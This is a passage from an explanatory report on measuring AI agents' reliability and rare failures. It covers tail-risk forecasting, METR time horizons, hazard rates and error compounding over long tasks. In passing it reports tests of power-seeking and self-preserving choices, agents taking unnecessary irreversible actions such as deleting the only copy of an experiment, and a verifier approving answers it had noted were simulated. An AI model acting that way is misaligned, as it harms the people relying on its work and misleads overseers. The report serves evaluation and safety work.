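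The researchers give each prompt a score of −log(−log p), where p is the prompt's chance of producing the behaviour. The score rises with p. If the theory applies, the highest score among n prompts rises linearly with log n. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

Because the line is straight, each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies the exponent of the worst prompt's chance by the same factor. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a chance of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has a chance of 10⁻⁴. The factor is then two-thirds. Applying it twice more gives exponents of about −2.7 for 10,000 prompts and −1.8 for 100,000, so the worst prompt in 100,000 has a forecast chance of about 1.7%.

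Small chances of harm also add up over many prompts. If each of 100,000 prompts had a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer would be 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts that asked Claude models for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest chance that any one prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 would produce such instructions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of the worst ones. However, the average error was a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that missed must often have missed badly.

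The researchers also applied the method to misaligned actions. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for AI assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then measured how likely the model was to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions under each set. The method's forecasts of the highest probability were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does as an agent with real tools.

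An operator should therefore treat such a forecast more as a warning than as proof that an agent meets a limit. The tests extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000. They also assumed that future prompts would resemble the test prompts, which they may not, because users find new uses for a system and attackers adapt. The line also depends on only ten prompts, so a different sample can change it considerably.

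### Cheaper ways to measure rare behaviour

Jones and colleagues mostly avoided repeated sampling by calculating the probability of one fixed harmful answer, which is quick but misses other wordings of that answer. No such shortcut exists for an agent that can fail in many ways. Measuring a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure on a single task by repetition would take tens of thousands of runs.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number of samples needed by altering the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correcting for the change. Suppose the altered model gives a harmful answer 20% of the time, and is 2,000 times as likely as the original to give each of those answers. The original's rate is then 0.2 ÷ 2,000, or 1 in 10,000. They could estimate a rate of that size from 500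 samples of the altered model. Sampling the original 500 times would produce no harmful answer about 95% of the time.

Their results show that a single run can miss harmful behavior. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when limited to its single most likely answer to each. Over 10,000 tries per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For one request, the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings raised the chance of a harmful answer from about 1 in 7 million to 1 in 700, so a tester who tries only one wording could underestimate the risk by a factor of 10,000.

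The technique requires access to the model's weights, which most operators don't have. A language model again judges the answers. Angell and colleagues tested only single answers from models that don't reason at length. They outline an extension to longer conversations, but the correction factors from each turn would be multiplied together, which could make the estimate very noisy.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a method for estimating how often a rare behaviour occurs without access to the model's internals. The method uses a series of increasingly severe thresholds. If 10% of responses pass the first threshold, and 10% of those that pass each threshold also pass the next, then 1 in 10,000 passes the fourth. Each step is common enough to measure. The method needs a severity scale on which milder failures lead towards the severe one, so it might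 not work for a sudden deletion with no milder version.

### Tail measures for whole workflows

Some recent work includes rare, severe failures in its metrics. *SHARP* (2026) compares language models mainly by conditional value at risk (CVaR) over the worst 5% of prompts. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) proposes fine-tuning agents to make their tail risk easier to forecast.

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure for an agent's whole workflow. It adds up the cost of every step in a run, then averages only the most expensive runs, with weights that rise with the cost. CVaR gives all runs in the tail equal weight. Suppose that in the worst 1% of runs, nine in ten cost $10 and one in ten costs $1,000. CVaR is then $109, while weights that rise steadily from zero across that 1% give about $198. The weights reflect how much more the operator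 fears the very worst cases.

They also replace separate limits for each step with one budget for the whole run, so risk taken early leaves less for later steps. With a limit of 2 units of risk per step, a ten-step run could accumulate 20 units without breaking any limit. With a shared budget of 10, an agent that has already used 7 can take another step only if that step's tail risk is at most 3.

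The budget is only as good as the estimate of each step's risk. Before a step, the system samples several possible outputs and scores them with fixed rules and a language model. With 20 samples, it would have an 82% chance of missing an outcome that occurs 1% of the time. A step that usually does no harm but occasionally deletes a database could easily pass, so the operator would still need a separate block on deletion.

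## METR's time horizons and the length of tasks

The Princeton researchers repeated the same tasks to see how much an agent's results varied. METR, a research non-profit, compares results on tasks of different lengths, measured by how long each task takes a skilled person. It estimates an agent's time horizon, which is the task length at which the agent should succeed at a given rate, such as 50% or 80%. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours should complete about half of ten-hour tasks, although it may need much less time than a person would.

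Few organisations could leave an agent unattended if it failed half the time. An organisation that requires 99% success would need to know how much shorter the tasks must be than those the agent completes half the time, and researchers' estimates of this differ by a factor of more than ten.

### From test results to a horizon

Most published analysis of time horizons uses a METR suite of 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take people from about a second to 30 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR times skilled contractors on the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed, or uses estimates where it has no reliable times. Each agent makes six attempts at every task, and METR scores each attempt as a success or a failure.

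For each agent, METR fits a log-logistic curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon (the task length at which its chance of success is 50%), and the slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the chance of success to 80% and solving for t gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β). With a slope of 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when METR introduced the method in March 2025, came close to this ratio, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

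The 50% horizon reached about 2 hours 17 minutes with GPT-5 in August 2025 and about 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. METR then needed longer tasks, because its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. On November 20, 2026, it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace it grows tenfold in a year. The models still fell short of people on open-ended work that requires judgment.

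### What a 50% success rate looks like

At the length of its 50% horizon, a model may succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. METR looked at tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to GPT-5's horizon. GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third of these tasks, failed in all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had a 50% chance of success, all six would have the same result on only about 3% of tasks.

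The pattern extends beyond GPT-5. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) analysed METR's results for 26 models. In 83% of cases, a model's runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed. If the runs had been independent and had the success rates that the fitted curve predicts, this would have happened in about 60% of cases.

An operator can therefore limit an agent to tasks it handles well, but six successes out of six are weak evidence that the agent meets a 99% requirement. An agent with a 90% chance of success would succeed six times in a row 53% of the time, and the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate after six successes is 39%.

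The number of very long tasks a model can complete depends heavily on the required success rate. A METR employee's blog post, *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, describes 19 software tasks that METR estimates would take people more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

### Why METR reports no 99% horizon

METR says that measuring a 99% time horizon accurately would take many more tasks. The tasks would have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to measure reliably how long they take humans. The results would also depend more on the choice of method and on any broken tasks.

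By the rule of three, showing 99% success at a single task length takes about 300 different tasks without a failure, more than the 228 METR has across all lengths. If mistakes in the instructions or scoring made 1% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect agent would score only 99%.

METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have followed very similar trends. Even if that is right, an organisation would still not know how long the 99% horizon is today.

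### Three curves with the same midpoint

In 2025 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord proposed a way to calculate the missing horizons. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute of a task, given no failure so far, is always the same. The time is again measured in human minutes. The 50% horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive element:

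chance of success = 0.5^(t/h).

An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would complete 25% of 20-hour tasks, because 20 hours is two half-lives. This is the earlier p^n formula with human working time in place of the number of steps. Ord thought that a constant failure rate fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter instead of two. A constant rate predicts an 80% horizon of 0.32 times the 50% horizon, compared with the 0.25 that METR measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

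In January 2026 Gus Hamilton tested this by fitting a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter k for the way the hazard changes:

chance of success = 0.5^((t/h)^k).

This is Ord's formula when k equals 1. The hazard falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates were below 1 for every model. Ord accepted the result in February, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, and withdrew his hypothesis. He noted that the models' values clustered around 0.6, while the value for people was about 0.37.

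A lower k raises an agent's predicted success rate on tasks longer than its 50% horizon and lowers it on shorter ones. It therefore reduces the length of task the agent can be expected to complete with high reliability. The table applies the three curves to an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, using plausible values for the slope and shape.

| Required success rate | Constant hazard | Log-logistic, slope 0.8 | Weibull, shape 0.6 |
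|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 13 minutes | 1 hour 46 minutes | 1 hour 31 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 31 minutes | 38 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 2 minutes | 31 seconds |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds | 6 seconds | 0.7 seconds |

At 80%, the log-logistic and Weibull curves differ by 15 minutes, which would be hard to detect with 228 tasks. At 99%, the log-logistic horizon is nearly four times as long as the Weibull horizon. This gap depends on the fitted slopes, and Ord reports a 20-fold gap from Hamilton's results. Hamilton found that the log-logistic curve fitted slightly better, while Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he considers it more plausible before looking at the data. Ord concludes that the data do not settle which curve to use, so 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

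If all horizons doubled every 3.6 months, this agent's successors would reach a 99% horizon of ten hours in about 22 months under constant hazard, 30 months under the log-logistic curve and 37 months under the Weibull. The difference between the curves is large for someone deploying an agent now, but it amounts to about 15 months of progress at the current pace.

### The uncertain end of the curve

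A 99% horizon falls among short tasks, where METR's curve has a known problem. Agents occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy for them. A steep log-logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability, so a few of them are enough to make the whole fitted curve flatter. Alexander Barry discusses this in a March 2026 METR note on how its modelling choices affect the results.

Barry demonstrated this with Claude Opus 4.6 by counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. The altered agent was at least as good on every task, yet its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. Some of the reasonable alternatives that Barry tried for recent models lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35%, and some raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

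One alternative caps the success rate at 99.5% however easy the task is. Barry based the cap loosely on research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. With the cap, the log-logistic agent in the table would have a 99% horizon of about 50 seconds instead of two minutes. It would have no 99.9% horizon, because it would fail more than one in 1,000 tasks at any length.

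Barry also tested how well each curve predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fitting. The log-logistic and Weibull curves did similarly well. A log-logistic curve with a single slope for all models predicted best, which suggests that METR has too little data to estimate a separate slope for each model. Since the slope largely determines the 99% horizon, differences between two models' extrapolated 99% horizons would be mostly noise.

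Nguyen and Fithian questioned whether each doubling of the time a task takes people adds the same amount of difficulty for AI, and used a model that let the amount vary. They found that tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as those that take 30 minutes, while difficulty rises fairly steadily outside that range. Raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their estimates were more accurate than those from a version of METR's method on all 12 measures of predictive accuracy they used. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

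This flat stretch matters for a 99% requirement because it makes the 99% horizon hard to measure precisely. Suppose an agent succeeds on 99.1% of two-minute tasks and 98.9% of 30-minute tasks. Its 99% horizon lies between two and 30 minutes, but an error of 0.1 percentage points in the measured success rates could move the estimate to either end of that range. Knowing that the agent fails about 1% of tasks throughout the range would be more useful than knowing its horizon.

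The human times are uncertain too. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the estimated times are within a factor of four. METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Errors in the times for these long tasks mainly affect the 50% horizon, but every extrapolated 99% horizon is based on that figure.

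### Whether the risk falls during a task

Hamilton's result seems to mean that an agent that gets through the first hour of a task is less likely to fail in the second. If so, an operator could concentrate human checks at the start. But METR's curve compares different tasks, and the same pattern could arise even if the risk of failure stayed constant within each task. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

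Suppose that at every task length, half the tasks are hard and half are easy. An agent has a 50% chance of failing in each hour of a hard task and a 5% chance in each hour of an easy one. It succeeds on 72.5% of one-hour tasks, 57.6% of two-hour tasks and 49.1% of three-hour tasks. Someone who read these figures as a single survival curve would conclude that the agent fails 27.5% of the time in the first hour, 20.5% in the second and 14.8% in the third. The apparent hourly failure rate falls because easy tasks make up a larger share of the agent's successes as tasks get longer.

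Ruiqi Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the curve reveals little about how the hazard changes within a task. In Zhao's model, each task has its own difficulty, which multiplies the hazard throughout the task, and the mix of difficulties is the same at every length. A log-logistic curve with a slope of 0.8 could then come from tasks whose hazard has a Weibull shape of 0.8 or higher, so the hazard within each task might be falling, constant or rising. Similarly, a fitted Weibull shape of 0.6 shows only that the shape within tasks is at least 0.6. When Zhao simulated tasks with a constant hazard and varied difficulty, the usual analysis gave a shape of 0.53, which would wrongly suggest a steeply falling hazard.

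Repeated runs supply some of the missing information, because two runs of the same task share its difficulty. In the example above, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed is the average of 0.5² and 0.95², or 57.6%. With a constant hazard, a single run of a two-hour task has the same success rate, because two consecutive hours carry the same risk as two separate ones. If the hazard rose during a task, the second hour would be riskier than the first, so the chance of two one-hour successes would equal the success rate for a single run of a task shorter than two hours. If the hazard fell, the equivalent task would be longer than two hours.

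Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs. For the ten most capable models in the newer of two datasets, two successes on a task were typically about as likely as one success on a task 1.4 times as long. Taken at face value, this means the hazard rises during a task, the opposite of what Hamilton's curve suggested. The result was statistically clear for nine of the ten models, but for none when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. None of Zhao's main analyses clearly supported a falling hazard.

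The test also assumes that the runs are independent. If server problems affected runs launched together, for example, their results would agree more often and the hazard would appear to rise. Comparing only runs from different batches avoids this problem, but Zhao could do so for only five of the ten models. Three of those five still showed a clear rise.

### The same steps in a longer task

Even with repeated runs, comparing a one-hour task with a two-hour task shows how the hazard changes over time only if the first hour of the longer task is as hard as the whole of the shorter one. METR's results can't confirm this assumption, because each task has only one length and the score records only whether the agent finished it. As long as success falls with length, a model that makes this assumption can usually fit the results even if the assumption is false.

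Zhao therefore tested the assumption with arithmetic problems that could be cut to any length. Each problem started from a number, and every step multiplied the current value by one listed number and added another. A 24-step problem was identical to the first 24 steps of a 48-step problem. In each of four experiments, a model attempted 100 problems eight times at each length, and Zhao compared its accuracy on the steps that the short and long versions shared.

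| Experiment | Model | Steps compared | Fall in accuracy in the longer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | First 24 of 24 or 48 | 15.5 percentage points |
| Replication | Qwen3-8B | First 24 of 24 or 48 | 14.0 and 12.8 points, with two sampling settings |
| Breakdown of causes | Qwen3-8B | First 24 of 24 or 48 | 9.5 points |
| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | First 48 of 48 or 96 | 31.5 points |

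In the pilot, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right when the problem ended at step 24, compared with 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. In the replication, which used the model's recommended settings, the longer problem's extra errors in the first 24 steps came mostly towards the end of them. Among runs that were correct through step 18, 1.8% failed in steps 19 to 24 when the problem ended at step 24, compared with 13.4% when it continued to step 48.

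Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell mainly because the prompt contained a longer list of numbers, although this added only 144 tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads). Asking for more steps from the same list had little effect. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer list accounted for about half of the fall, and asking for more steps also seemed to reduce accuracy. Part of the reduction from asking for more steps may have come from runs that gave no readable answer, which Zhao counted as failures.

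These were small open models doing arithmetic, not agents using tools, so the size of the effect may differ for agents. But an agent's longer tasks often come with longer instructions and more files. If those make the early steps harder, the hazard could appear to rise in METR's data even when it is constant within each task. Whether the hazard rises or falls during agent tasks therefore remains unknown.

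When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value after step 24 and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a new problem, its error rate returned to that of a short problem. An operator could divide long tasks similarly, but would need a way to verify each intermediate result. Without these checks, dividing the work may not help, because under constant hazard it doesn't change the whole task's chance of success.

### Using the curves for a 99% requirement

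An organisation can rely on METR's growth rate more than on any particular horizon. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. It therefore makes sense to retest, within a few months, tasks that are slightly too long for today's agents.

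The organisation can also use the curves to rule out some uses without further testing. For an agent with a ten-hour 50% horizon, the success rate on one-hour tasks would be 93% under constant hazard, 86% under the log-logistic curve and 84% under the Weibull. All three rates are well below 99%, so the organisation should not let the agent do varied hour-long tasks unsupervised. It could still allow this for particular tasks that it has tested separately, since agents are much more reliable on some tasks than on others of the same length.

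For five-minute tasks, the predicted success rate is 99.4% under constant hazard, 97.9% under the log-logistic curve and 96.2% under the Weibull. Only the first would meet the requirement, so the curves can't establish whether the agent is reliable enough. The organisation can test this directly, because it only needs the agent's success rate on the tasks it will do, not its 99% horizon. A test of 300 five-minute tasks is enough to identify a clearly unsuitable agent, since the expected number of failures is about two under constant hazard, six under the log-logistic curve and 12 under the Weibull.

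Proving that a suitable agent meets the requirement takes more tasks. An agent that succeeds 99.4% of the time has only an 18% chance of completing 300 tasks without a failure. A test of 3,000 tasks that allowed up to 20 failures would still demonstrate 99% success with 95% confidence, and this agent would have nearly an 80% chance of passing it.

The organisation should draw these tasks from its own work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier ones. METR's contractors also know less about a task's background than a company's staff, so they take longer. If an employee needs an hour for a job that would take a newcomer three, looking up one hour on METR's curve would overstate the agent's chance of success.

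The gap between benchmark tasks and real work may be large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's results with the horizons OpenAI and Google reported for their own internal work. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These are one commentator's extrapolations, not METR's measurements, but an error even a tenth that size would matter to a company choosing which tasks to delegate.

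Even an accurately measured 99% horizon would limit only the average error rate, because METR scores each run as a success or a failure. Severe errors, such as deleting a user's files, would still need their own limit.

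## Experiments on agents that work in long chains of steps

METR scores only whether an agent finished a task, so its results can't show how one step affects the next. Other researchers have varied the number of steps or recorded whether each step was right. An organisation that sets an error threshold for a single step needs to know whether that threshold still holds when the agent takes twenty steps. In some experiments, agents succeeded much more often than the product of their per-step success rates would predict, and in others much less often. According to *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), it is an open problem whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks.

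### Twenty requests in a row

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on requests to simulated online services. A typical task starts with a failure, such as a nightly download that the service rejects because an access token has expired. The agent has to renew the token, fetch the data and report it. The researchers chained as many as 20 such tasks within one simulated service, where some later tasks depend on the results of earlier ones.

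GPT-5.5 solved 94.9% of the single tasks. If it solved each part of a 20-part chain independently at that rate, it would complete 35% of the chains. It actually completed 40 of 55 runs (72.7%). Those runs came from only 11 chains, so the 90% confidence interval is wide, from 45.5% to 90.9%, but entirely above 35%. The pattern held across the 19 models. Excluding two chains that no model ever completed, they succeeded in 74.4% of runs, against a prediction of 41.4%.

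Wan and colleagues offer two explanations, one of which is how the runs were graded. The grader checks the final answer, the final state of the service and those earlier results that later parts depend on. It doesn't check every part, and the median successful run made only 14 tool calls for 20 parts. The formula would give the right answer if only about six parts could ruin a run, since 0.949⁶ is 73%.

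The other explanation is that a model's failures are related, so a model that copes with the early parts of a chain tends to cope with the later ones. The failures were also concentrated in particular chains. Of the nine chains that at least one model completed, the models succeeded in 4% of runs on one, 18% on another, and about 92% on the other seven, almost the same as their 93% on single tasks. An operator with these nine workflows would do better to find the two with low success rates than to multiply error rates.

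The researchers didn't measure how much each explanation contributes. Until someone does, the result can't justify a looser per-step threshold for a workflow in which every part matters.

### Errors that lead to more errors

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models on synthetic tasks of up to 32 steps, such as keeping track of several account balances. In the longer runs, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last, and agents rarely recovered from an error. In a separate task, agents had to follow a hidden chain of links by calling a tool. Qwen2.5-72B always succeeded with four links but succeeded only 13% of the time with 16.

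Most of the models were small or old by late 2026, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so the results are weak evidence about current agents. The fall in accuracy is also hard to interpret. If a step counts as wrong whenever the balance is wrong, one early error lowers the score of every later step, even if the agent does the later sums correctly. Mittal's projections for longer tasks also call for caution, because Mittal projects 42% success over eight steps, citing a mean per-step reliability of 0.61, but 0.61⁸ is only about 2%.

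Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, avoided the scoring problem by marking each step against the model's own previous answer. They gave each model a list of words, each paired with a number. On every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best in the main test, Qwen3-32B, made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

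To find out why, the researchers rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Only the history differed, so this is good evidence that earlier errors cause later ones. Larger models handled long conversations better, but their accuracy also fell when their earlier answers contained errors. Qwen3 models that reason before answering showed no such drop, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

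Asking models to verify their previous answers gave mixed results, partly because they made new mistakes while verifying. Hiding all but the most recent turns worked better in this task, where a model needs only the latest total. But in Mittal's tasks, shortening the visible history made success rates fall faster, so an operator can't assume that clearing an agent's memory will stop errors from spreading.

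Errors can also persist in the agent's work. *ChainSWE* (2026) gives coding agents a series of bugs in one program. In one mode, the agent starts each bug from a version in which the earlier bugs have been fixed correctly. In another, it inherits its own earlier fixes but starts a new conversation for each bug. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, report that agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started from the corrected version and 36.5% when they inherited their own changes. Nearly half of the later failures, 318 of 663, were on bugs that the same systems could fix from the corrected version.

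*SWE-Milestone* (2026) has agents add a series of features to a program, so defects in early work are still present during later work. Peng and colleagues report that agents scored about 80% or more on features attempted separately, but the best score on continuous work was 38%. They caution that some of this drop may be the ordinary effect of needing more steps to succeed.

### A million steps without an error

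In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The researchers gave each move to a fresh call of GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, and completed the puzzle without a mistake.

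Voting made this possible. For each move, the system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the answer that first leads by k votes is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

The researchers measured an error rate of about 1 in 1,000 for answers of normal length. Without voting, this rate would produce about 1,000 wrong moves. Requiring a lead of two votes reduces the expected number of wrong moves to about one, which gives a 35% chance of a perfect run. A lead of three reduces the expected number to about 0.001 and raises the chance of a perfect run to 99.9%.

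Few business tasks meet the conditions behind this result. The researchers supplied the strategy, so no agent had to plan. Each agent saw only the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, so it had no long history of mistakes to imitate. The system could tell exactly whether two answers matched, and it discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, since those were more often wrong.

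The errors also had to be nearly independent. In two trials on the same 10,000 moves, no move went wrong both times. Voting would fail on any step where the model's most common answer is wrong. A small share of hard steps can also make a perfect run unlikely. If 1,000 of the million moves had an error rate of 10%, requiring a lead of three votes would leave about 1.4 wrong moves on average and a 25% chance of a perfect run. In the actual run, one move took 18 rounds of voting.

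This was also a single run, and one success shows with 95% confidence only that the success rate is above 5%. But the votes settled at the rate the theory predicts, which makes a much higher success rate plausible.

### Why the results differ

Peng and colleagues propose a common measure for such experiments. The tester runs the agent on each stage separately, multiplies the success rates to get a prediction, and calculates

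residual = ln(predicted success / actual success).

An agent that succeeds on each of four repairs 80% of the time should complete all four 41% of the time. The residual measures the gap between predicted and actual success without explaining its cause. If the agent completed all four only 10% of the time, the residual would be 1.4. For GPT-5.5 on the 20-part chains, the residual is about −0.7 because the agent did better than predicted.

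Grading can move the residual in either direction. A chain looks easier than its parts if the grader doesn't check intermediate results, and harder if the grader fails a run for a mistake the agent later corrected. Errors with shared causes tend to make the residual negative, because when a few workflows or misunderstandings produce most of the errors, the remaining runs go better than expected from the average error rate.

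Inherited errors raise the residual unless the agent can repair them. In Sinha's task the model could see its earlier wrong answers, and in *ChainSWE* the agent had to build on its own flawed code. Meyerson's system settled each move by vote before the next agent saw the result. Voting worked there but brought only a marginal improvement for Sinha and colleagues, probably because their model could still see its earlier mistakes when it voted.

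The effect of task length also depends on the type of task. Khanal and colleagues compared tasks that take people under five minutes with tasks that take two hours or more, giving partial credit for unfinished work. The average score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. Peng and colleagues contrast a hundred independent renamings with a database change on which several later changes depend. The renamings involve more steps, but an error in one has little effect on the others.

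### Whether agents repair their errors

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs in which human annotators had marked the first mistake. In software engineering, 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of those that followed a wrong one. For tasks in a computer terminal, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Part of the difference may come from hard tasks, which have more wrong steps throughout, so the figures don't prove that one error causes the next.

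For the same overall error rate, such clustering leaves more runs free of errors. At the software rates, about 4.8% of all steps are wrong in the long run. If those errors were independent, 25% of 28-step runs, the average length, would contain none. With the errors clustered, about 43% would.

Recovery depended strongly on the feedback an agent received. After a first mistake, software agents still solved the task in 72% of runs. They usually failed to notice the mistake in their own reasoning, but a failing test or an error message exposed it. Terminal agents usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19% of such tasks. Since noticing an error is not enough, an operator who wants an agent to recover more often should look for ways to give it a clear test of its work.

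Wang and colleagues report worse results. In their 95 failed runs, the error first appeared at a median of 18% of the way through. In 68 runs (72%), the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 19, they acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" but still approved the answer. Agents responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by retrying or changing the plan, but no response fully removed the error.

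Claude, a language model, did the annotation, and the researchers had no people repeat it. They did compare its annotations of 88 runs with existing human labels, and in 59% of these runs Claude placed the origin of the error within one step of the mistake that people had marked as decisive. The sample contains only failed runs, and an agent that fully repaired its error would usually have succeeded and been left out. The result on recovery therefore describes only failed runs, and estimating the chance of recovery requires studies that include successes, such as Rahman's.

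The claim that errors start early has better support. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,794 runs of coding agents by hand and found that failures typically began within the first few steps and often stayed hidden until the agent could no longer recover. This pattern could arise even if early steps are no harder than later ones, because an early error has more time to do damage. An agent that gets stuck can also add dozens of useless steps, which makes the error look earlier as a share of the run.

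### A refund in twenty steps

Suppose a shop's agent handles refunds in 20 steps. The steps include identifying the customer, finding the order, checking the delivery date, applying the refund policy and working out the amount, and the last step sends the money. Each step has a 0.5% chance of error. If errors are independent and a single error spoils the task, the agent handles 0.995²⁰, or about 90%, of refunds correctly.

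The shop could add a check after every step. The table shows how much depends on whether the check leads to a repair.

| Check after each step | Error rate left per step | End-to-end success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 90.5% |
| Catches nine errors in ten, and the agent repairs half of those | 0.275% | 94.6% |
| Catches nine errors in ten, and the agent repairs them all | 0.05% | 99.0% |

Checks also raise false alarms. If each check wrongly stops 1% of correct steps, about 18% of error-free refunds will be interrupted at least once.

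A model that reviews the agent's work may catch fewer than nine in ten of the agent's errors. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in long runs, and the best found it in 27% of the software runs and 32% of the terminal runs. Finding the exact step in a long record is harder than judging one refund step, so a check after each step could do better. Ordinary code can check many refund steps without a model, for example by confirming that an order belongs to the customer or that the refund is no larger than the price paid.

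### The payment needs its own limit

The payment is the only one of the 20 steps that the agent can't undo. Suppose the payment step goes wrong once in 10,000 times when it has the right customer and amount. Even with the best checks in the table, at least one earlier step is wrong in 0.95% of refunds. If each of those errors leads to a wrong payment, the agent sends the wrong payment in about 0.96% of refunds, which is 96 times the payment step's own error rate. Without the checks, it would send the wrong payment in about 9% of refunds.

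Making the payment step perfect would barely change this, so the limit has to cover wrong payments from any cause, including those where the agent correctly carries out a mistaken instruction from an earlier step. In the earlier review formula, q, the chance of error, must also include errors from every cause. For a $5,000 refund, a $5 review that catches every error is worthwhile when q is above 0.1%. If the shop used the payment step's own error rate of 0.01%, it would skip the review, even though the true rate of 0.96% is high enough to justify it.

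If the shop will accept one wrong payment in 10,000 refunds, it could add a final check that stops 99% of wrong payments, which would reduce the rate from 0.96% to just under 0.01%. The check should start from the customer's original request and the shop's own records. If the agent has found the wrong order, a check that only recalculates the refund from that order will miss the mistake.

As in the earlier example of a ruinous payment, testing the check separately is quicker than confirming the final error rate directly, which would take about 30,000 complete refunds. If the check stopped all of 300 realistic planted errors, that would support the 99% figure. A few hundred complete refunds would show roughly how often wrong payments reach the check.

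A high end-to-end success rate can't replace a limit on irreversible actions, because an agent can do serious harm on the way to a correct result. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their runs, some of them in runs that the benchmarks had scored as solved. None of the actions was necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. One agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment, then finished its task and passed.

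### When a per-step threshold is enough

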